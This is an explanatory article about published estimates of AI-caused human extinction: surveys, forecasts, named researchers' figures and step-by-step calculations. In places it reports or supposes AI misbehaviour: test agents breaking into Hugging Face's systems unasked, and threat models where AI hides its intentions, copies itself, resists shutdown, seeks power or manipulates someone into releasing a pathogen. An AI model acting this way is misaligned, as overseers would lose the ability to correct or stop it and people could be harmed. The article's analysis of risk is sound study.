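# Estimating, stating and living with a small probability of human extinction from AI

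## What the claim says and how it reached the public

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think a future version could kill every human being, and many of them put a number on the likelihood. Their estimates range from nearly zero to above 99%. Researchers have argued over the risk since the mid-2000s, mostly among themselves, and many who would estimate it at 5% or 10% also save for old age and raise children. Outsiders tend to find this combination hard to believe. It raises the questions of what such a number means and what someone who accepts it should change about their life.

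The argument reached the general public in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He also claimed that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. This claim spread furthest, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

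Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," which CBS News quoted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, joined in, posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers, especially senior ones, believe their technology could cause extinction, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

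The three men made different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe, and he gave a date but no probability. Marks described developers in general, and his full wording, in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, includes "similarly bad outcomes" as well as extinction. Only Hubinger gave his own estimate, a probability of "more than 10%" that all humans will die in a period that runs to 2036. That is a lower bound, so he could think the probability is 11% or 60%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Hubinger's figure was not Anthropic's official one. Coxon and Hubinger were both worried about future systems. Coxon told CNN that current systems carry no extinction risk because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, and Hubinger called the risk from them low.

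### The reaction

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Similar earlier warnings had mostly stayed inside the industry. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks events had primed the public. In July, OpenAI agents being tested had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to, and OpenAI had since announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. It also helped that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects he asked AI safety groups to amplify him. Lambert considers this opportunism rather than a political campaign.

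Many people dismissed the affair as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion and warnings of extinction make its product sound powerful. Coxon replied that he had left after four months, while employees must stay six months before their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That answers the charge that he was promoting his own shares, but Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic. The software blogger Sean Goedecke gives a broader answer in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. He notes that people in this circle were publishing the same fear by 2008, when talk of AI was still science fiction and there was little to sell. Their sincerity is not evidence that they are right, however. Lambert also accepts that Coxon is sincere, but he thinks the fear is badly exaggerated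 and says that people at the big laboratories work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

Other critics objected to the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, so a figure from an "alignment science lead" sounds more authoritative than it is. Gold would prefer that researchers describe the danger without giving a percentage. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to outsiders it sounds as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

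Executives and governments also disagreed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Coxon's accusation was narrower than many of his readers supposed. He told reporters that he expected the pressure of the race to make Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he had not seen it do so.

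### Two claims in one sentence

Someone who is asked about the risk of human extinction from AI might answer, "There is a small but nonzero risk, and I am enjoying my life." This answer combines a claim about the world with a claim about how to live. The risk depends on engineering, politics and biology, not on anyone's mood. Whether to go on enjoying life depends partly on the size of that risk, but also on a person's duties, temperament and ability to do anything about it.

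People can accept either half of the claim and reject the other. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents even a 5% chance as grounds for extreme alarm and for shutting down the entire field. Someone who agrees may accept the risk and find the cheerful tone grotesque, though a person can want the field shut down and still enjoy life. Lambert thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it is not worth discussing, and anyone who shares that view can be happy without having to reconcile their happiness with the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts the odds of doom at 99.99%, would object to the word "small", but his estimate does not settle how he should spend his remaining years.

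A person may believe that AI could cause human extinction and also believe that no desperate act of theirs would reduce the danger. Onlookers often confuse the two beliefs. Goedecke describes people who thought the researchers must be lying, since anyone who truly believed in the danger would do something desperate instead of posting about it. According to Goedecke, many researchers also believe that a well-aligned superintelligence is humanity's best long-term protection, and that if somebody is going to build one, a careful builder should get there first. Their calm conduct is therefore weak evidence about what they believe.

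The phrase "small but nonzero" can also describe either a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-ten chance, which is a hundred thousand times larger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the Anthropic researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which is accurate but much weaker than the claim in Hubinger's post.

### The terms

A handful of terms remove most of the confusion.

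| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of every human being | A plague that kills 99% of people falls short of it |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects | People survive, but AI systems keep lasting control over them |
| Credence | A person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) | Hubinger's credence in extinction from AI within a decade is above 0.1 |
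| Conditional probability | The probability of one thing given another | A 20% chance of extinction, given that someone builds superhuman AI |
| Time horizon | The period to which a stated probability applies | "Within the next decade", written in 2026, runs to 2036 |
| Expected value | The sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability | A one-in-ten chance of $1,000, and otherwise nothing, is worth $100 |

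Conditional probability causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years, a 20% chance of extinction if it does, and no chance of extinction from AI otherwise. Their overall estimate for the decade is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so quoting the 20% without its condition doubles their stated risk. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, and "most people could die". That statement also needs careful reading, because it is conditional and it predicts an existential catastrophe but not extinction, which would mean the death of everyone.

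A credence also differs from a measured frequency. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but Gold is right that Hubinger's figure comes from his judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are still informative. Someone who says "more than 10%" is denying that extinction is "practically impossible", and two people who compare estimates can find out that they disagree. How much weight an estimate deserves depends on the reasons behind it.

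The informal name for a credence of this kind is "P(doom)", from the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum for the "rationalists", a community that prizes rigorous reasoning. It remained jargon there and among AI researchers for over a decade. It came into wide use in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and another eminent AI scientist, Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the dangers. Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", so it is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure, which answered a different question. Surveys of AI researchers also often combine extinction with similarly severe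 outcomes.

### Why some researchers expect it and others doubt it

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that an AI would become very dangerous once it surpassed people at enough things, even if it did not match them at everything. Those who expect this soon usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors, each generation speeds up the next, and people can no longer follow what is happening. The resulting system would pursue goals, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that they are good. Marks describes the current techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A powerful system with the wrong goals might kill people because they stood in its way, or it might kill them unintentionally, which Goedecke compares to road builders paving over an anthill.

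Switching the system off might not work, because one capable of that much harm could presumably also hide its intentions, copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown. Researchers call this loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this step of the argument some support, since the agents used methods that nobody had asked for, but it falls well short of showing that they could defeat a determined effort to stop them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarised it, judged that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. People could also misuse an obedient system to make biological weapons or wreck the infrastructure that everyone depends on. Among the ways an AI itself might kill everyone, Goedecke ranks an engineered pathogen first and a nuclear war second.

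Doubters dispute different steps in this argument. Lambert doubts that self-improvement will run away. He argues that building models involves human bottlenecks that automation will not remove, and that AI skill is uneven, superhuman in mathematics and software engineering but poor in intuition and creativity. He therefore expects AI to help with AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. He does think cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating. He thinks the swarms of agents behind incidents like the one in July were trying to do the task people had set, in ways nobody had foreseen. A reader replied under his essay that this is not very reassuring, because any widely used system will eventually receive a badly specified or malicious task. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.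 In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts answered no. That sample is too small to show how common the view is, but some specialists evidently reject the premise outright.

Another doubt concerns the word "all", since a plague or a nuclear war might spare people in remote places, and 1% of humanity is still about 80 million people. Goedecke dismisses this doubt. He writes that the right policy would be the same whether AI threatened 99% of people or everyone, and that an AI able to kill nearly everybody could probably kill the rest. The point about policy is fair, but it doesn't make extinction more likely. An AI would also need some reason to hunt down survivors, which it might lack if it were obeying a terrorist or killing people as a side effect. Someone can therefore give 10% to a catastrophe that kills billions and a much lower probability to human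 extinction.

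## Reading the published estimates

Published estimates of the risk range from below 0.01% to above 99%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. To tell these apart, a reader can check four things about any figure: which outcome it covers, by when, on what condition, and who gave it. News reports often leave out or misstate one of these. For example, in the body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger gives more than 10% for extinction "within the next decade", but the summary at the top gives the figure for "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

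### The question behind the number

When reading an estimate, it usually matters most which outcome it covers. In April 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for several bad outcomes, including about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that most people would die in that time. Lists of famous people's P(doom) usually give 50% for him. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that leads to extinction.

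Some widely quoted figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of harms such as more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, over five years. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* sets this result beside Hinton's remark to the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. The two 10% figures refer to events of very different scale, since a million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive and a bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

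People who give the same probability for the same outcome can also disagree about the next ten years. Someone who says 10% by 2100 may expect nearly all of the risk to come after 2050, whereas Hubinger gives at least 10% before 2037. Other estimates have no date. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% for extinction, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

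Both estimates are also conditional: Irving's 50% assumes that somebody creates superintelligence, and Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger for those three years, his overall estimate would be 35%. Readers can't work out his actual overall estimate without knowing how likely he thinks a slowdown is, so his 70% isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's 10%.

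Another mistake is to read the percentage of people who are worried as the probability of extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll measured how common the worry is, not how likely extinction is, and a respondent could be worried while thinking the probability was 1%. The same is true of a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

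Even professionals can misreport what an estimate measures. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%. An expert who is sure that progress will be slower, but who expects a quarter of the others to disagree, would give about the same answer. FRI first published the result as the probability of a rapid path and corrected it after readers objected, according to an update in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

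### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, the largest survey of its kind at the time, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals gave predictions.

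AI Impacts put three versions of its extinction question to different groups. In the general version, it asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A second group answered the same question limited to the next 100 years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A third group estimated the chance of these outcomes resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Logically, that figure should have been no higher than the first, because AI could also destroy humanity while under someone's control. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to picture. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least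 a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the 1,321 respondents gave 5% or less, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described a run of headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which was part of the outcome in the survey question, and presented the median of widely scattered answers as a consensus. Many respondents were also not clearly optimists or pessimists. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

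AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. It then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

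The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when many of them choose either 5% or 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The series suggests that concern grew between the two rounds, though by less than the medians imply. The publication date is also misleading. The researchers answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the public argument over Coxon's resignation, so the results don't reflect any effect of either event on their views.

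Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and the people who ignored the email may think differently from those who answered it. Christiano tried to estimate the effect in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 round. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. The share giving at least a 10% chance to something on the scale of extinction would then fall from the reported 40% to about 20%. The same correction to the later round's 51% would still leave about 26%. Nobody has shown that the bias is that large, or even that it runs in this direction. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list.

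### Forecasters with a track record

A researcher who is very good at training models may still be poor at predicting how people will use them. FRI tried to address this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on resolved questions, and specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and climate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then spent months in teams reading each other's arguments and revising their forecasts. FRI offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

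In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave about 3%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Individual answers were much further apart than the two medians. With seven answers of exactly zero left out, the 5th percentile across superforecasters and experts was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. Second-hand accounts may omit which group gave an estimate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction as "near 3 per cent", which is the AI experts' figure and roughly eight times the superforecasters'.

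The tournament's results so far give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' number to the experts', though on most subjects the superforecasters' record would be such a reason. By 2025 enough of the short-range questions had resolved for FRI to compare the two groups. It found that they had been about equally accurate, and that there was no clear relation between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that summer.

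This weakens the argument for deferring to the superforecasters on extinction, since they underestimated how quickly AI would advance. But it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth, because someone can misjudge how soon AI will win mathematics medals and still judge correctly how hard it would be to kill everyone. Nobody can check the long-range forecasts for most of a century, or at all if humanity goes extinct.

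### People who were already worried

The highest survey results come from people who chose to think about the subject. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so extinction from nuclear war or an engineered plague would also count.

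The outcome includes disempowerment, which matters a good deal here. One respondent put extinction below 10% and most of the risk on permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas about risk, and that calling the result the opinion of "AI safety leaders" overstates what it covers. The organisers accepted that the group leans towards concern.

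*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports still higher figures from an audience at Harvard. Soares gave a short talk there in March 2026 based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him. Attendees answered the AI Impacts question by picking one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. They were asked to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which should push estimates up. Estimates should also be higher among people who chose to attend a talk based on that book.

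The change in estimates during the evening is more informative than their level. The average rose by about six percentage points in roughly an hour. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to show that expertise protects against persuasion, and some of the newcomers may simply have heard good arguments for the first time. Still, a newcomer's estimate depends heavily on whom they last listened to. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so the exercise would be worth repeating with a sceptic as the speaker.

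### Asking the machines

Many people now ask chatbots for this probability. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, five times at each setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, far narrower than the surveyed researchers' range of 0% to 70%.

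Language models learn from human writing, including articles about earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that their answers are independent judgements. Because their training text overlaps, two hundred models provide something closer to one independent opinion than to two hundred. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets "about 10%" from each has learned roughly what people have written, with most of their disagreement left out. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. Simple averaging would not explain this pattern, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

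### The main figures side by side

| Source and date of answers | Sample | Outcome | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median about 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
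| AI Impacts, 2023 | A separate group of AI researchers | The same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 attendees of a public talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI development goes largely unimpeded | None | Median range 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
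| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 10.0% |

Only the tournament participants estimated the probability of extinction by itself, and their medians are the lowest in the table. The outcome in every other row includes disempowerment, and nobody knows how respondents divided their answers between the two. The researchers' 5% and 10% therefore cover more than the probability that every human being will die. The difference in outcome can't explain all of the gap, since the tournament participants were also different people answering at an earlier date.

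### Figures from named people

The most widely circulated estimates come from famous people, who mostly gave them in interviews and posts. These estimates vary even more in what they refer to.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Doom from AI, "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" | April 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade | September 2026 |
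| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | July 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction, if somebody creates superintelligence | October 2026 |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
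| Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher | 70–80% | "Doom", with no stated horizon | April 2025 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | "Doom", with no stated horizon | Undated |

This list includes only people who were asked and were willing to answer, and strong opinions make better interviews, so we can't tell from it how common each view is. Most researchers have never published a number, and some with strong views avoid giving one. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This is a stronger statement about timing than his 2023 figures, but it includes no number to add to the table.

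A single number can also leave out how a person arrived at it. In June 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Anyone who averages Hinton's lower figure with those of his colleagues counts the colleagues' opinions twice. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave 10–90% in July 2023. A range that wide is hard to use in a calculation, but it shows that Leike thought neither safety nor disaster was close to certain.

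### Why the estimates disagree

Selection explains part of the pattern. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to go into AI safety, attend its meetings and answer its surveys. Kestin and Soares point out that selection could also lower estimates, since few people would choose a career building something that they thought would kill their children. Neither the summit nor a machine learning conference therefore provides a neutral sample.

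People also disagree about how fast AI will improve. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year difference. A researcher thinking of 2098 has little reason to expect extinction by AI this century, because that date doesn't leave the decades for something to go wrong that 2042 does.

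However, expected dates explained only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates at the summit. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Nearly all the respondents expected such systems by the 2040s, and the relation might be stronger in a group that included people who expect them in 2150 or never. Among these respondents, most of the disagreement must be about what happens once the systems exist.

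One disagreement is over whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* presents two positions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a smarter and more strategic system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since people already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the AI would probably fail at the physical work, because the steps of building an organism have to happen in the right order and conditions, and a single mistake ruins the whole thing. Larsen would presumably reply that Xing is describing how hard the work is for human scientists. The disagreement depends on how far intelligence can substitute for trial and error in a laboratory, which no survey has measured.

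Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises the more basic objection that scientific claims must be falsifiable and predictions of doom are not. No experiment could confirm a 10% chance of extinction, and humanity's survival would not refute it. But parts of the argument for the risk can be tested, including whether models hide their intentions and whether safety training still works as they become more capable. An estimate based on such findings can be revised when they change. Khlaaf's criticism applies more strongly to people who cannot name anything that would change their estimate.

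The last large difference is whether a forecaster assumes that society will respond. Someone who gives a low estimate may think that the technology is not very dangerous, or that it is so dangerous that governments will stop it. Someone who holds the second view should support regulation more strongly than the low number suggests. Commenters on a post by the political writer Richard Hanania make this point and conclude that low forecasts don't show that regulation is unnecessary.

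The study of 272 experts shows how much this assumption can matter, although for a smaller disaster than extinction. The experts estimated each risk twice, under business as usual and with practical safeguards in place. With safeguards, the number of risks they gave at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years fell from 18 to five. The remaining five included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Respondents to the extinction surveys mostly have to make their own assumption about safeguards, and they are never asked what it was. Two researchers who agree completely about the technology could therefore give estimates of 2% and 30% because one trusts governments more.

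### What the spread tells a non-expert

Hanania points out that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave more than 25%, with some as high as 100%. He writes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here the experts can't agree on anything.

The survey answers do rule out some claims about the experts. About three-quarters of those who replied gave at least a 1% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction, so AI researchers as a group can't fairly be said to regard the danger as science fiction. Only a minority gave more than 50%, so they can't be said to expect to be wiped out either. For either claim to hold, most of the people who ignored the survey would need to have very different views from those who answered.

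If some people put the risk at 0.01% and others at 99%, it doesn't follow that the true risk is somewhere in the middle. Different ways of averaging the same estimates can also give results that differ several-fold. If 5% of researchers are certain of extinction, that doesn't make the chance of extinction 5%. Those researchers might all have made the same mistake, or they might be the only ones who have followed the argument to its conclusion.

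Wide disagreement means that many of these people are badly wrong, since a risk cannot be both one in ten thousand and nine in ten on the same definition and evidence. Outsiders have no track record from which to tell who is wrong. FRI's check was the best attempt so far, and it favoured neither the worried nor the unworried. Someone who adopts one expert's number is therefore mostly choosing whom to trust, and should be less confident in the number than the expert is.

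How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Another commenter under Hanania's post argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. That is plausible for a government, which can spend billions on prevention in either case. The difference matters more to one person deciding how to live, because 17% is more than eight times 2%, and that person can't tell from the surveys which figure to use.

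## Working out an estimate of one's own

People can try to make their own estimate instead of using an expert's, though it is easy to put off. The mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he long resisted thinking about the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom). In practice, people multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, average other people's estimates, or count how often similar things have happened before. With any of these methods, they first need to specify the outcome and the date.

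### Multiplying the steps

The best-known calculation by steps is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and end up taking it from humanity. He divided this route into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied. To see whether the number of premises had distorted his answer, he also regrouped them into three, all of which have to come true by 2070:

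1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the world strategically.
2. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
3. The power-seeking systems that people deploy disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

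Both versions of the argument gave about 5%. Carlsmith doubted that this was much of a check, since he had become used to thinking in six steps. His low-end and high-end values for the premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%. He first wrote the argument in 2021 and had raised his figure to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

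Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then thought the figure should be nearer 4%. Both men used the same list of premises, so a fault in the list would skew both estimates, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

A sceptical reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* posted a similar calculation on a web forum. It has five steps, and each probability assumes that nothing earlier has averted the disaster. The table compares the reviewer's numbers with an invented, gloomier set.

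| Step | Reviewer | Gloomier |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 2.6% | 15% |

The gloomier column still gives people a 50% chance of success at each of their two attempts at alignment, so it isn't extreme. Each of its entries is less than twice the reviewer's, but the product is nearly six times as high. Two people can agree on the outline, differ modestly at each step, and end up with one above Hubinger's 10% and the other below it. Both totals include disempowerment as well as extinction. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction, the figures for extinction alone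 are about 0.6% and just under 4%.

Another forum writer went through 11 common reasons for not expecting doom, judged how likely each was to hold, and arrived at a 31% chance of doom by 2040. The writer then lowered this to 2.8% by multiplying it by 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's end had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters give low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried.

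The three discounts had the largest effect on the answer. Together they come to 0.09, so the answer could not have exceeded 9% even if the steps had made doom certain. The writer also made the mistake of applying the discounts to a probability. Discounts of this type, called Bayes factors, measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and they apply to odds. Applied correctly, they turn 31% into 3.8%.

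The choice of evidence was even shakier. The low superforecaster figure came from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which the institute deliberately recruited 11 sceptics to argue with 11 people who were worried. The writer also admitted expecting an answer between 1% and 5% before starting.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The multiplication rule does not require the steps to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, but each probability has to take the earlier steps as given. An easy mistake is to judge each step on its own. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and any one method has a 10% chance of failing if alignment is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. Each of two methods then has a 30% chance of failing, and multiplying gives 9% for both. The correct figure is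 13%, the average of 1% if alignment is easy and 25% if it is hard, because one method's failure makes it more likely that alignment is hard and that the other method will fail too. The reviewer meant the two 0.3s to allow for this. If the 0.3s didn't, the total should have been 3.7% instead of 2.6%.

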